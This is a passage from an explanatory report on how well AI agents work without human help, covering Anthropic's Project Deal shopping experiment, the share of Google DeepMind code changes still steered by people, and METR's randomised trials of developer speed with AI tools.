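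A completed purchase can also be a mistake. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had correctly inferred his taste, but a short question would have saved him the money. Anthropic had ruled out such questions for the experiment and does not recommend using agents this way.

Project Deal doesn't provide a completion rate for ordinary shopping. If each deal covered one item, at most about 37% of the roughly 500 listed items sold, but an unsold item is not a failed task if nobody wanted it. To measure a completion rate, researchers would have to give agents fixed orders from real shops and count how often the right goods arrived at an acceptable price without human help, as well as any duplicate orders and returns. Fortune's trial of Vendo involved real deliveries, but it was a single episode with about 25 people trying to cause trouble.

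### Programmers at work

Software companies have far more experience of agents in real use, but mostly with agents that people supervise. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. At most about 12% were therefore unaided. The share of code that AI writes is a poor proxy for independence, because a programmer may have planned the change, corrected the agent and rewritten the most important line.

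The 88% figure counts a brief hint the same as an afternoon of repairs, and it doesn't show how difficult the other 12% were. If programmers give agents harder work as the agents improve, the share of tasks needing help could stay the same even as the agents become much more useful.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test a separate question, whether supervised agents save time. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. METR needed the tasks done without AI as a comparison, because the developers' impressions alone would have wrongly suggested a speedup.

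The result applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who already knew their code, so it is poor evidence about agents in late 2026. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (uncertainty range: 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

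METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the real speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks where they expected AI to be especially useful. METR decided to redesign the experiment.
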